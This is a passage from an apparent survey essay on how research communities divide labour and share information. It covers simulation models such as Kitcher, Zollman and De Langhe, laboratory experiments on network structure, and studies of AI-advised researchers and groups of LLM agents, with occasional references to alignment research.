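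These results depend on researchers knowing a great deal. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 researchers who were rewarded for how much they raised a project's chance of success. The researchers chose between two projects that were equally promising, except that one, the harder project, needed more people. When every researcher could see what all the others were doing, most worked on the harder project, which was the right division for a community of that size. Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how far each researcher could see. At half the original distance, most worked on the easier project, and at less than about 30 per cent of it, nobody worked on the harder one. Researchers who could see only a few colleagues on the easier project overestimated how much they would add to it.

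Muldoon and Weisberg also let researchers disagree about how easy each project was. This sent between 1 and 12 per cent of the 500 to the wrong project, and about 17 per cent in a community of fifty. But *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola 2015) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's suggestion that differing estimates of success might be enough to spread people across projects, even if they all want only the truth. Both can be right, because Muldoon and Weisberg's researchers already divided well without disagreement, whereas Goldman had in mind people who would otherwise all choose the same method.

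Suppose that each of the ten chemists independently has a 60 per cent probability of judging X-rays the better method, and otherwise prefers models. With k = 0.5, the average chance of success is about 0.90. If each has a 90 per cent probability of preferring X-rays, the average falls to about 0.79. Following intuition therefore divides researchers well only if their intuitions differ substantially, and Shimi's observation that researchers drift in the most obvious direction gives some reason to doubt that they will.

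Other critics doubt that the priority rule deserves so much praise. Romero (2017) argued in *Novelty versus Replicability* that it discourages replication, so a field might cover many projects without learning which of their results are reliable. Rubin and Schneider (2020) pointed out in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads, which can disadvantage marginalised researchers.

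### Searching without a map

Kitcher's chemists choose from a short list of methods and know how promising each one is. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon simulated researchers who had to discover which approaches were any good. They used a grid of 10,201 squares, each representing one combination of research question, instruments, methods and background theory. A square's height represented the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid had two hills, but most of it was flat and worthless, and the researchers started there.

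Weisberg and Muldoon gave their simulated researchers three ways of searching. Independent researchers moved uphill and ignored everyone else. Followers looked at the neighbouring squares and preferred those that others had visited and found to be better. Mavericks preferred squares that nobody had visited. The mavericks did far better than the others, and the followers did worst. Weisberg and Muldoon also reported that mavericks stimulated followers, because adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of valuable squares the group visited from 17 to 28 per cent.

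Much of this came from mistakes in the computer code, which Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson reported in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). On flat ground, the independent researchers stood still 98 per cent of the time, although under the published rule they should have kept moving. The followers should have moved to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the code also let them move if it was equally good. A follower alone on flat ground would therefore step onto a new square, go back to the one it had just left, because that square was visited and equally good, and keep moving between the two forever.

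| Ten researchers of one kind | Found both peaks, original code | Average steps | Found both peaks, corrected code | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The two teams ran their simulations under somewhat different conditions, so it is safest to compare the three kinds of researcher within each version. After the corrections, the mavericks lost their large advantage and the independent researchers did best. Alexander and colleagues also counted the squares visited by followers separately from those visited by mavericks, and the mavericks' stimulating effect on followers disappeared. A hundred followers covered 23 per cent of the valuable squares alone and 21 per cent after fifty mavericks joined them. The mixed groups had improved only because the added mavericks were exploring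 too.

Alexander and colleagues then tried more complicated landscapes, in which a researcher's position was a list of beliefs and the value of each belief depended on some of the others. When these dependencies were random, copying a colleague's successful change of belief made no difference to how well researchers eventually did. When the landscape was smoother, copying helped a great deal, in one case cutting the average search from 994 steps to 508. The best way to search therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers rarely know in advance. Alexander and colleagues concluded only that this model had failed to show the value of variety, not that variety is useless.

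They also distinguished two meanings of "division of labour". Researchers may work on different approaches, or they may choose approaches in different ways, as mavericks and followers do. The coding errors weaken the case for mixing mavericks and followers, but they do not affect Kitcher's argument for covering several methods, which is the main argument that the parallel-work view depends on.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, partly restored the case for mixing research strategies. She replaced what she considered implausible features of the original model, and distinguished explorers, who look for new approaches, from researchers who extract more from approaches that others have found. In her model, a community benefited from having both, provided that its members were not too inflexible in choosing new topics or too ignorant of work unlike their own. Rival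 programmes whose members stopped reading one another's work would not meet this condition.

### Starting several projects and choosing later

Kitcher's chemists divide once, but a field can also start several approaches and drop most of them after seeing early results. The economist Richard Nelson analysed this strategy in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), using the case of a planner with several possible designs for the same product. Early cost estimates are unreliable, but some initial work on a design makes its estimate much better. The planner can therefore pay for the first stage of several designs and complete only the one that then looks best.

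Suppose the first stage of any design costs £3 million and reveals what the rest will cost. Before that stage, the planner knows only that the remaining cost is normally distributed, with a mean of £100 million and a standard deviation of £20 million. A single design would cost £103 million on average. Starting four designs would cost £12 million, but finishing the cheapest would cost only about £79 million more on average, for a total of about £91 million. A fifth design would cost slightly more than it saved. If the first stage cost £10 million, the planner should start only two designs, and even that would save little compared with starting one.

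Nelson's analysis supports running many projects in parallel when the early stages cost little and reveal a lot, and when the designs may turn out very differently. The early stages do cost little in some theoretical fields, where a few people can work out an idea in a year or two. It is harder to ensure that early work reveals which approach is better. Nelson's planner compares every design by its cost and the time it will take, but researchers without shared standards may look at the same early results and disagree about which programme to drop. Karnofsky, for example, conceded that he and Soares might judge the same alignment papers differently.

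### When researchers disagree about what success is

Kitcher assumed that anyone could tell whether a proposed structure for the molecule was correct. Weisberg and Muldoon likewise assumed that everyone working on a topic judges the importance of results in nearly the same way. Kitcher had first allowed researchers to have different goals and measures of merit, but then set these differences aside to keep the mathematics manageable. For a field without a paradigm, the assumption of shared standards is the most important simplification in the models.

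The example of the ten chemists shows its effect. Suppose that k is 0.5, that the six X-ray chemists would never accept a structure found by building models, and that the four model-builders would never accept X-ray evidence. The X-ray chemists would put the community's chance of success at 0.665, and the model-builders would put it at 0.259. Neither group would care about the combined figure of 0.925. For the X-ray chemists, dividing the community has lowered the chance of success from 0.695 to 0.665 and gained nothing. The loss is small because returns diminish quickly, but the division no longer has the benefit that justified it.

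De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argued that having several standards also changes how researchers compete. By a standard they meant the shared concepts and assumptions that tell researchers which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Researchers who share a standard compete for the same reward, but its size depends on how many people think the problem important, so they all benefit when more researchers adopt their standard. Switching to another standard takes work, because a researcher must learn its techniques, open problems and community. De Langhe and Greiff compared this to the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats, each of which became more useful as more people bought it.

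In their simulation, 1,000 researchers chose repeatedly among five standards. Each researcher had a preference between 0 and 1 for each standard, drawn at random, and gave it the score

preference + c × (the standard's share of recent output).

Each researcher then contributed to the standard they scored highest, which raised its share in the next round. In the score, c measures how much researchers care about working where others work. For example, a researcher might have a preference of 0.9 for a standard with a fifth of the output and 0.5 for one with three-fifths. If c is 0.5, the scores are 1.0 and 0.8, and the researcher stays with the small standard. If c is 1.5, the scores are 1.2 and 1.4, and the researcher joins the large one.

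When c was zero, the five standards kept roughly equal shares. At larger values, whichever standard happened to start slightly ahead grew faster than the rest, and when c was 1 or more, every researcher eventually adopted it. No researcher could then have a reason to leave, because the dominant standard's bonus was at least as large as any possible difference in preference. De Langhe and Greiff did not assign the standards any quality, so nobody could have predicted the winner from the quality of its work.

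De Langhe and Greiff next let researchers retire and newcomers join, with each newcomer's chance of starting in a given standard proportional to that standard's size. When c was below 1, no standard now stayed dominant forever. In one run with c = 0.75, the leading standard attracted just over 40 per cent of researchers around the hundredth round and then declined. When c was 1 or above, a standard that had taken the whole field kept it. They also let researchers grow more attached to a standard the longer they worked in it. With 500 researchers and c = 1, this delayed complete agreement from about 66 rounds to between roughly 390 and 520, but did not prevent it. Commitment to one's own programme can therefore keep rival programmes going for a long time, even in a field that will end up with only one.

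De Langhe and Greiff concluded that Kitcher's findings about a single standard do not carry over to several. The wish for credit spreads researchers out within one standard, but it can bring them together when there are several, whether or not they have gathered around a good idea. A field left alone may therefore lose its variety too soon. Their simulation does not show how often this happens, because they had not measured c for any real science and did not allow new standards to appear. It also cannot show that agreement does harm, since no standard was better than another. Soares's description of alignment, in which each new leader sets off in a new direction, would fit a low c. Funders and employers who favoured one programme would probably raise it.

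De Langhe later allowed researchers to invent new theories, in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014). If A people work on a theory and have already made P contributions to it, the expected value of another contribution is (A + 1)^α/(P + 1), where α measures how much people gain by working together. A new theory starts with a value of 1. With ten people, the existing theory remains more valuable than a new one for about forty rounds if α = 2.5, but loses its advantage after one round if α = 1. In this model, every theory eventually runs out of good problems, so none can dominate forever.

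When α was low, the community produced most if everyone explored new theories. De Langhe suggested that this might help explain why fields without textbooks, standard methods or specialised tools are structured so differently from fields that have them. The result gives some support to parallel work in a young field, where joining an established programme may bring few advantages. But De Langhe measured the community's success by adding up the value of work on every theory, and rival camps may not agree that each other's work has any value.

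De Langhe and Greiff advised making it easier to move between programmes. They suggested that students learn several approaches, or at least the history of their field, before it becomes too hard to leave the dominant one.

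## Models of how much rival groups should learn from each other

Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated researchers divided themselves among projects better when they could see what more of their colleagues were working on. But when researchers also read one another's results and change their minds in response, full communication can lead a whole community to abandon its best approach.

### How a community can lose the better option

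The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger with a model that two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, published in 1998. It describes a bandit problem, named after the slang for a slot machine, because a gambler can find out which machine pays best only by playing them. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, replaced the gambler with a group of medical researchers. They know how often an old treatment works, but a new one could be better or worse. Each round has four steps:

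1. Every researcher uses the treatment that they currently think is better.
2. They count how many of their patients recover.
3. They show the count to the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. Everyone uses Bayes' theorem to revise their confidence in the new treatment, based on all the counts they have seen.

Patients on the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one. Once every researcher prefers the old treatment, they get no more evidence about the new one, so they never have a reason to try it again.

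Suppose that an old treatment works half the time. A new one works 60 per cent of the time, but researchers know only that its rate is either 60 or 40 per cent, and each of them is 80 per cent confident that it is 60. In the first study of the new treatment, three out of ten patients recover. This result is about a fifth as likely at a rate of 60 per cent as at 40, so a reader's confidence in the higher rate falls from 80 to 44 per cent. A treatment that works 60 per cent of the time produces three or fewer recoveries in ten about 5.5 per cent of the time. If everyone reads the study before starting their own, they all return to the old treatment and the error remains. If only two colleagues read it, the others continue testing the new treatment, and their results can later correct the mistake.

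Pooling more results before acting also protects the community. Suppose researchers share all their results but agree to give 100 patients the new treatment before anyone reconsiders it. At that point, they will abandon it only if 48 or fewer patients recover, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. If they reconsider after every patient, they eventually abandon it about 20 per cent of the time. They share just as much in both cases, so the harm comes from giving up on an option while there is still little evidence about it.

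In Zollman's example, four researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour it each run a test, and each gets a result that is one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse. After all four share these results, even the most confident researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, so nobody tests the treatment again. If she had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another test. When the treatment is better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

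All four researchers do what Soares recommended and work on whatever they find most promising. They start with different opinions, but reading the same evidence brings their judgements close enough that they all make the same choice.

### Sparse contact and stubborn researchers

Zollman simulated communities of researchers choosing between an old option and a new one that was always slightly better. He ran the simulation 10,000 times for each pattern of contact and counted how often the community came to agree on the new option. In a circle, each researcher hears only from two neighbours. In a wheel, one member of the circle also exchanges results with everyone else, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. Circles did best, then wheels, then complete networks. With ten researchers, an old option that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent, circles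 agreed on the new option in about 97 per cent of runs and complete networks in about 89 per cent. But when complete networks reached the right answer, they reached it much sooner.

He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks with fewer links were generally more reliable. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that cutting any one of them would have split the group in two. When the new option did worse than expected, about four times as many researchers changed their minds in a complete network as in the most reliable one. Sparse links keep a misleading result in one part of the community while researchers elsewhere carry on testing. They also slow the spread of good results, so sparse networks take longer.

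Bala and Goyal had found an extreme version of the same effect. Under mild assumptions, an infinitely long line of researchers, each in contact with two neighbours, is certain to find the better option. That certainty disappears if the line gains a "royal family" whose results everyone sees, because unlucky results from the family can mislead everyone at once. The family's central position may not be the cause, since Zollman compared all the possible patterns of contact in small networks and found that unequal contact made no difference to reliability. A field in which everyone reads everything would have the same problem even if no laboratory were especially famous.

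In a second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman called what these communities need "transient diversity", a period in which a community keeps pursuing several approaches before settling on one. It should last long enough that people do not discard a good theory too early, but not so long that they never agree. His historical example was research on peptic ulcers, in which most researchers dropped the correct bacterial explanation for decades.

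Zollman found that stubbornness can also preserve diversity. In the example of the 60 per cent treatment, a researcher who starts out 99 per cent confident in it gives it up only after three studies as bad as the first. But stubbornness has a drawback, because someone equally confident at the start that the new treatment is worse needs about six typical studies by other people before changing sides. According to Zollman, combining stubbornness with sparse contact makes the diversity "too stable", and the community does worse than with either alone.

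Unlike Kitcher's, these results support the parallel-work view without relying on rewards. Kitcher's chemists needed the prospect of a prize to take up the less likely method, whereas Zollman's researchers all work on what they think is best. The community stays divided because they have seen different evidence or hold strong opinions. A researcher who overrates their own programme may even help the field by continuing to test it after others have lost interest.

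### When sharing less only costs time

The advantage of sparse networks depends on how hard it is to tell the options apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. Zollman had used success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent and given each researcher 1,000 results per round. With those settings, a study of the better option yields fewer than 500 successes about 46 per cent of the time, making that option look worse than the other. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better option's rate to 51 per cent, the circle's advantage among ten researchers fell to less than two percentage points, and it vanished at 52.5 per cent and above. At 52.5 per cent, only about 5 per cent of studies make the better option look worse, and a few colleagues' results are usually enough to correct the error.

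Large communities also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, a complete network found the better option 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. A circle found it every time but needed 1,977 rounds. Few fields would wait almost a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point, especially if they thought time was short.

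Sharing less therefore helps only when researchers are few, each study is small and the options are nearly equal. A young field without a paradigm may well meet the first two conditions. But Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that it seems odd to tell people to ignore each other's data when good data are scarce. They preferred remedies that let everyone use all the evidence. A community can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory, which has the same effect as waiting for the hundredth patient. Alternatively, some of its members can keep investigating an approach that looks unpromising.

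Kummerfeld and Zollman modelled this last remedy in 2016, with researchers who sometimes tried the option they thought was worse. Sparse networks performed better when researchers rarely did this, but complete networks performed better when they did it often enough. Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model too, with researchers trying the apparently worse option 5 or 35 per cent of the time, and found that both effects shrank as the choice became easier. A field that reliably supports work on unpopular approaches therefore has less to gain from restricting communication. It may need funders to pay for that work, because whoever tests an unpromising option is likely to lose out personally, while everyone benefits from the result.

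Groups can also work separately for a limited time. Four teams produced images of a black hole from the same Event Horizon Telescope data, each using its own method and without contact with the others. They compared the images only when they had finished, so one team's mistake could not influence the rest, and they could soon learn from each other's work.

### Disagreement that never ends

Several other habits that look like faults can, in moderation, make a community slower to settle and more often right. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, mentions confirmation bias, modelled by Gabriel and O'Connor, and disregard or distrust between groups, modelled by Wu and by Fazelpour and Steel. But Zollman also warns, citing Wu and O'Connor (2023), that some of the same mechanisms are particularly likely to polarise a community. Confirmation bias, for example, delays agreement on a poor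 option when it is mild but can prevent agreement on any option when it is strong.

In the bandit model, distrust can keep a community divided over which treatment is better. Suppose the new treatment is better, but half the researchers prefer the old one and ignore results from anyone who disagrees. They don't test the new treatment themselves and they disregard the only people who do, so they never find out. O'Connor and Weatherall showed in 2018 that distrust can polarise a community in this model even when researchers at first only give less weight to evidence from people who think differently.

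In these models, rival programmes can come together after one succeeds only if members of each still read the others' results and give them some weight. Researchers who stop doing this may miss the success.

It also matters whether researchers see one another's evidence or only their conclusions. Zollman's 2025 overview illustrates this with a bag that contains either mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the fourth person draws two blue and one red, after hearing three people say "red". The first person must have drawn at least two red, so the first and fourth people's draws combined are either evenly split or favour red, and the second announcement adds a little more support for red. The fourth person therefore also says "red", and people later in the line reason in the same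 way. In this way, a group of perfectly rational people can agree on the wrong colour even if their combined draws favour the right one. Researchers who know which programme their colleagues have joined, but not why, are in a similar position.

### Copying whatever looks successful

The researchers in Zollman's model can count recoveries accurately, but those simulated in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) cannot tell how good their theories are. The paper studies success bias, the tendency to copy whichever approach currently looks most successful. Hiring committees and funders often reward this tendency, and it seems a sensible way to avoid wasting effort.

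Each of their 2,301 simulations modelled a world of three to eight variables. The variables followed regular patterns in some regions of this world, and experiments anywhere else returned random noise. Between 20 and 200 researchers carried out 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. Each researcher's theory was a small neural network trained to reproduce the patterns in the data that researcher had collected. In each round, some researchers exchanged data and some copied parts of a colleague's network. The researchers whose theories fitted the data worst usually did the copying. They nearly always copied from whoever seemed to have the best theory when success bias was strong, and chose almost at random when it was weak.

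Louis and Dubova scored every theory on its perceived success, which was how well it fitted data the researchers already had, and its actual success, which was how well it predicted 1,000 new observations they never saw. Perceived success was generally higher than actual success, even in communities where nobody copied anyone, and the gap widened sharply as the number of variables grew. One cause was overfitting, in which a flexible theory can match chance patterns in its own data so closely that it looks excellent but predicts new data badly.

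The table shows how the quality of theories changed as success bias became stronger. A correlation near zero means almost no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Quality of theories | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Average perceived quality | 0.17 |
| Average actual quality | −0.05 |
| Actual quality of the worst quarter | 0.36 |
| Actual quality of the best quarter | −0.57 |

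Success bias barely changed the average quality of theories, but it improved the worst ones and made the best considerably worse. Researchers with poor theories gained by copying better ones, but this also made them more alike and left fewer of them exploring alternatives that might have turned out better still. When success bias was strong, predictions within a group typically differed about a quarter as much as when it was weak.

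Louis and Dubova looked separately at communities whose most copied members really did have good theories. Even in these communities, when success bias was strong, the best theories had a median error of about 88, compared with 68 in communities without success bias. Accurate judgement helped people find the best theory available, but gathering around it made them less likely to find a better one.

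Louis and Dubova then used a search procedure to adjust the communities' habits to maximise perceived success. The resulting communities had a strong success bias and the most flexible theories allowed. Compared with communities with random habits, they ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success. A field could therefore adopt worse habits while every sign of progress its members can see improves.

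How much this matters depends on whether a field needs one excellent theory or needs to avoid terrible ones. The parallel-work view assumes that one success is enough, in which case success bias is harmful. Where a single bad theory could do great damage, improving the worst theories might be worth it even if the best ones end up less good. Alignment may have both needs, because one good method might be enough to make AI systems safe, but a company could also cause a disaster by relying on a bad one.

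These simulated researchers were much simpler than real ones. Everyone in a community had the same copying habits, nobody could hold two theories at once, and theories only predicted numbers. Louis and Dubova also noted that influence in the communities with adjusted habits was about as unequal as citations are in five real sciences. This is weak evidence that real scientists behave the same way, because citations can be unequal for many other reasons. For example, older papers have had longer to collect them.

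### The same advice for everyone

Researchers can also become alike by consulting the same adviser. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates communities whose members can all ask one AI system for advice. It uses an NK landscape, a standard model of problems whose parts affect one another. A research strategy consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and its score is the average of their contributions. Each decision's contribution also depends on K other decisions.

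If K is zero, a researcher can find the best strategy by improving one decision at a time. With a higher K, this method may fail. Suppose a team is considering a new statistical model and a new kind of data. Its strategy scores 0.6 with neither, 0.4 with the model alone, 0.3 with the data alone and 0.9 with both. If the team starts with neither and changes one thing at a time, either change lowers its score, so it stays at 0.6. Modellers call such a position a local peak. On a landscape with many local peaks, a community does better if its members start in different places and do not all move to the same peak.

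Fazelpour and colleagues modelled communities of 100 researchers facing 20 decisions, which allow just over a million strategies. Each researcher had the expertise to explore only 5, 10 or 15 of the decisions. In any round, a researcher might copy a more successful neighbour, try changing one decision, or ask the AI system. The system could advise only on the ten decisions that suit computation. In its simplest form, it recommended the settings that the community's most successful researcher was using for those ten. Researchers accepted the advice only if it raised their score.

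This uniform advice reduced the communities' diversity by 25 per cent on average, but it did not always lower their scores. It helped when researchers consulted the system only in moderation and the ten computational decisions were largely independent of the other ten, so that good settings worked regardless of the rest of a researcher's strategy. When the two halves were more closely linked, the advice had little or no lasting benefit, and frequent use did harm. Settings that suited the leading researcher often did not suit anyone else, and researchers who rejected the advice had lost a round they could have spent exploring. Even good advice could draw everyone to the same local peak too soon.

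AI was worse in the long run for communities with more expertise. Communities whose researchers could explore only five decisions still benefited slightly at the end, because the system filled gaps in their knowledge. Those whose researchers could explore fifteen also did better at first, but often finished with lower scores than similar communities without AI.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the system recommended the settings of a researcher picked at random from the top tenth, which helped only when the two halves of the problem were nearly independent. In the second, it looked at each researcher's whole strategy and suggested the single most useful change. This personalised advice raised scores under a much wider range of conditions, and light use of it preserved diversity or slightly increased it. The advice worked even better when researchers focused their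 own efforts on the decisions that the system could not advise on.

The personalised system had an unrealistic advantage because it had exact information about how every change would affect a researcher's score. The researchers also saw their true scores, so bad advice wasted at most one round. Researchers like Louis and Dubova's, who lacked this check, might accept a bad recommendation because it fitted the data they already had. Uniform advice could therefore do more damage than this model suggests in a field where researchers cannot easily tell whether their theories are good.

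In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on Zollman's work and similar models to argue that developers should build teams of AI agents that approach problems differently. Running many copies of one system would probably not be enough, because the copies may have the same preferences and make the same mistakes.

### From simulations to real fields

A simulation lets its author change one habit while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with a real science. It also has a known right answer, so Louis and Dubova could measure how far their simulated researchers were misled. But nobody has measured the corresponding quantities in a field such as alignment. The ideal amount of contact depends on how evenly matched the rival approaches are and how much each study reveals, and researchers could estimate neither without already knowing a great deal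 about the answer.

Rosenstock and colleagues therefore treat these models as descriptions of what might happen, which researchers can use to decide what to look for in real communities. They give more weight to results that appear in many models. For instance, both bandit models and landscape models indicate that diversity helps with hard problems and adds little to easy ones. Zollman's 2025 overview reports that experiments on people have supported some of the models' predictions, but many others remain untested.

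All of these models, like Kitcher's, assume that researchers agree on what a result means. In Zollman's model, everyone counts a patient's recovery as a success and revises their confidence by the same rule. Alignment researchers, however, disagree about whether controlling a weak AI system shows that a method will work on a stronger one. Suppose that an optimist considers each such success one and a half times as likely if the method will work on stronger systems than if it will not, while a pessimist considers it equally likely either way. Both start out 50 per cent confident that the method will work on stronger systems, and both read the same five successful studies. The optimist rises to 88 per cent and the pessimist stays at 50, although both have reasoned correctly from their own assumptions. Sharing more such studies would move them further apart, and sharing fewer would only hide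 the disagreement. To converge, they would need to run a test after agreeing on how to interpret its result.

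## Laboratory experiments on groups that share more or less

Simulated researchers copy one another by rules a programmer chose, and a small change to those rules can reverse the result. Laboratory experiments use people, who decide for themselves when to copy. Typically, volunteers all search for good solutions to the same problem while the experimenter controls who can see whose work.

### Fast and slow networks

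Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind, published in 2012 as *Collaborative learning in networks*. Groups of 16 people searched a hidden landscape for the point with the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, everyone chose a point on a map, learned its payoff, and saw the choices and payoffs of three other members. Mason and Watts arranged these contacts in eight patterns. Information had to cross an average of 2.2 links to get from one member to another in the most compact pattern, and 3.9 in the least compact.

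An earlier simulation by Lazer and Friedman had predicted that slower networks would do better on difficult problems because their members would explore for longer. Mason and Watts found the opposite. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of Mason and Watts's games and estimated that each extra link in the average distance between players lowered a player's score by about 4.65 points per round. By that estimate, players in the fastest network scored about 8 points more per round than those in the slowest. If each game is treated as separate evidence, a relationship this strong would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. If only the eight network averages are treated that way, the figure is about 8 per cent, so the result is less secure than it would be with 232 independent games.

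Mason and Watts thought the simulation had failed because real people copied only partly and inaccurately. In the reanalysis, people chose a point close to a contact's previous choice 54 per cent of the time. By the last round, the average distance between two members had fallen from 43 squares to 10 on a map about 100 squares wide, so they were still searching a fair-sized area. Spreading news quickly did little harm because it did not bring everyone to the same place.

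This is evidence against slowing communication down for its own sake. It is less informative about separate work, because everyone in the experiment had three contacts.

### Groups that work apart and then meet

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, gave 144 students a game in which they combined three ingredients at a time to make remedies for a virtual virus. Two of the 56 possible starting remedies gave the player a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 opened a path of discoveries leading to A3, and B1 opened a separate path leading to B3. To go further, a player needed A3 and B3 together.

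The scoring made it hard to change paths. The six starting ingredients belonged to two hidden types, each with ingredients worth 6, 8 and 10. A remedy that used all three ingredients of one type scored 48. Replacing the 6 with the other type's 6 halved the score to 24, so a player who changed one ingredient at a time saw only a loss.

The students played 72 trials in groups of six. In 12 groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each trial. The other 12 groups each consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's work. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three trials.

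| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

A gap as large as the one in the last row would arise by chance in fewer than one in 200 such experiments. The fully connected groups led at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 trials. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path and had little reason to try the other.

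All seven partly connected groups that found both A3 and B3 went on to combine them. In three of the five that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path. If three pairs chose at random between two paths, they would all choose the same one a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve. Separation allowed the pairs to diverge but did not ensure that they would. Derex and Boyd also designed the game to require combination, and they did not test groups whose pairs never met, so their result supports working apart for a while and then exchanging results.

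In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked volunteers in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, with 17 attempts at each map. Volunteers saw the other two members' routes after every attempt, after every third attempt, or never, in which case they worked entirely alone. In a second set of trials, volunteers could also reload their own best route with one click.

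| Contact | Someone found the shortest route | The same, with saved routes | Different routes tried, without saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 39.1% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 39.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 38.1% | 30.5 |

Without saved routes, groups in occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact, and their average route was just as good. Isolated groups had a worse average but found the shortest route almost as often as groups in occasional contact, and the small difference could easily be chance. If a field needs only one success, this experiment is a reason to avoid constant contact, but only a weak reason to prefer occasional contact to none.

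Volunteers in constant contact often came close to the correct route and then stopped exploring. They had all but two or three legs right in 18.5 per cent of rounds, but improved on such a route only 2.9 per cent of the time. Volunteers in occasional contact got that close in 10.6 per cent of rounds and improved 8.9 per cent of the time. Even the person with the best route improved most after seeing the others' routes. Those routes were worse overall but contained correct legs that the leader had missed. A researcher may similarly learn from a rival programme that is doing less well overall.

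Saving routes removed most of the differences between the three kinds of group. It raised the average quality of routes but led people to try fewer new ones, much as constant contact did. People can therefore stop exploring even when nobody influences them, because they keep returning to their own earlier work.

### Why the results differ

Derex and Boyd attributed their disagreement with Mason and Watts to differences between the two tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump from any point to any other, so one lucky guess could rescue a group that had settled on a mediocre spot. In the remedy game, a player far along path A had to give up a good score and work through several poorer remedies before path B became worthwhile, so a group that had lost its variety could not easily recover it. Research programmes that take years to learn and develop seem closer to the remedy game in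 this respect.

Working separately is also more useful when people can combine their results. A traveller can borrow a few good legs from another route, and a player with A3 can use someone else's B3. Bernstein and colleagues did not expect intermittent contact to help on problems so irregular that nearly identical solutions differ greatly in quality, because borrowing part of a good solution would then be useless. On a very simple problem, exploring would bring little benefit. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), an earlier experiment with number-guessing games, likewise found that the best network depended on how much exploration the problem needed.

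How people copy also affects the results. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 data science competitions, each between a team with a fast network and a team with a slow one. Participants adopted a colleague's statistical model only if it scored better than their own, and the team with the slow network won every time. Mason and Watts's players copied more loosely and kept some variety even in fast networks.

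In a simulation, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, could make either fast or slow networks do better by changing the copying rule. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that fast networks did better when members copied the most common solution, and slow networks did better when members copied the best one. A new solution presumably spreads slowly if people wait until it is common before copying it, which gives a well-connected group time to explore.

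People can also use their contacts to solve problems together. In a simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups whose members only copied often did worse than the same number of people working independently. Groups that mainly collaborated did best when everyone was in contact. When members collaborated first and copied later, both the best result and the average were good.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what the experimenters measured. Mason and Watts mainly measured the average payoff over the whole game, which favours groups that reach a decent spot early. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, constant contact also looks good by that kind of measure, and looks bad only when judged by how often somebody found the shortest route. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of this research, similarly argues that many disputes about good and bad networks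 are about whether a task rewards wide search or the refinement of a known solution. The best result matters more than the average for the parallel-work view.

### Groups of AI agents

Since 2024, researchers have repeated some of these experiments with AI agents instead of people. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) used a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. Groups whose members' contacts changed over time outperformed fully connected groups, as Derex and Boyd's results would suggest.

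He and colleagues put groups of 16 agents on Mason and Watts's eight networks, using new landscapes. Without further instructions, the agents chose the exact centre of the map for 7,677 of their 7,680 first guesses, and the choice of network made no clear difference to their scores. Adding a sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. Faster networks then did better, as they had with people, but average payoffs differed by less than 3 points across the networks, so the shared starting point mattered much more than the choice of network.

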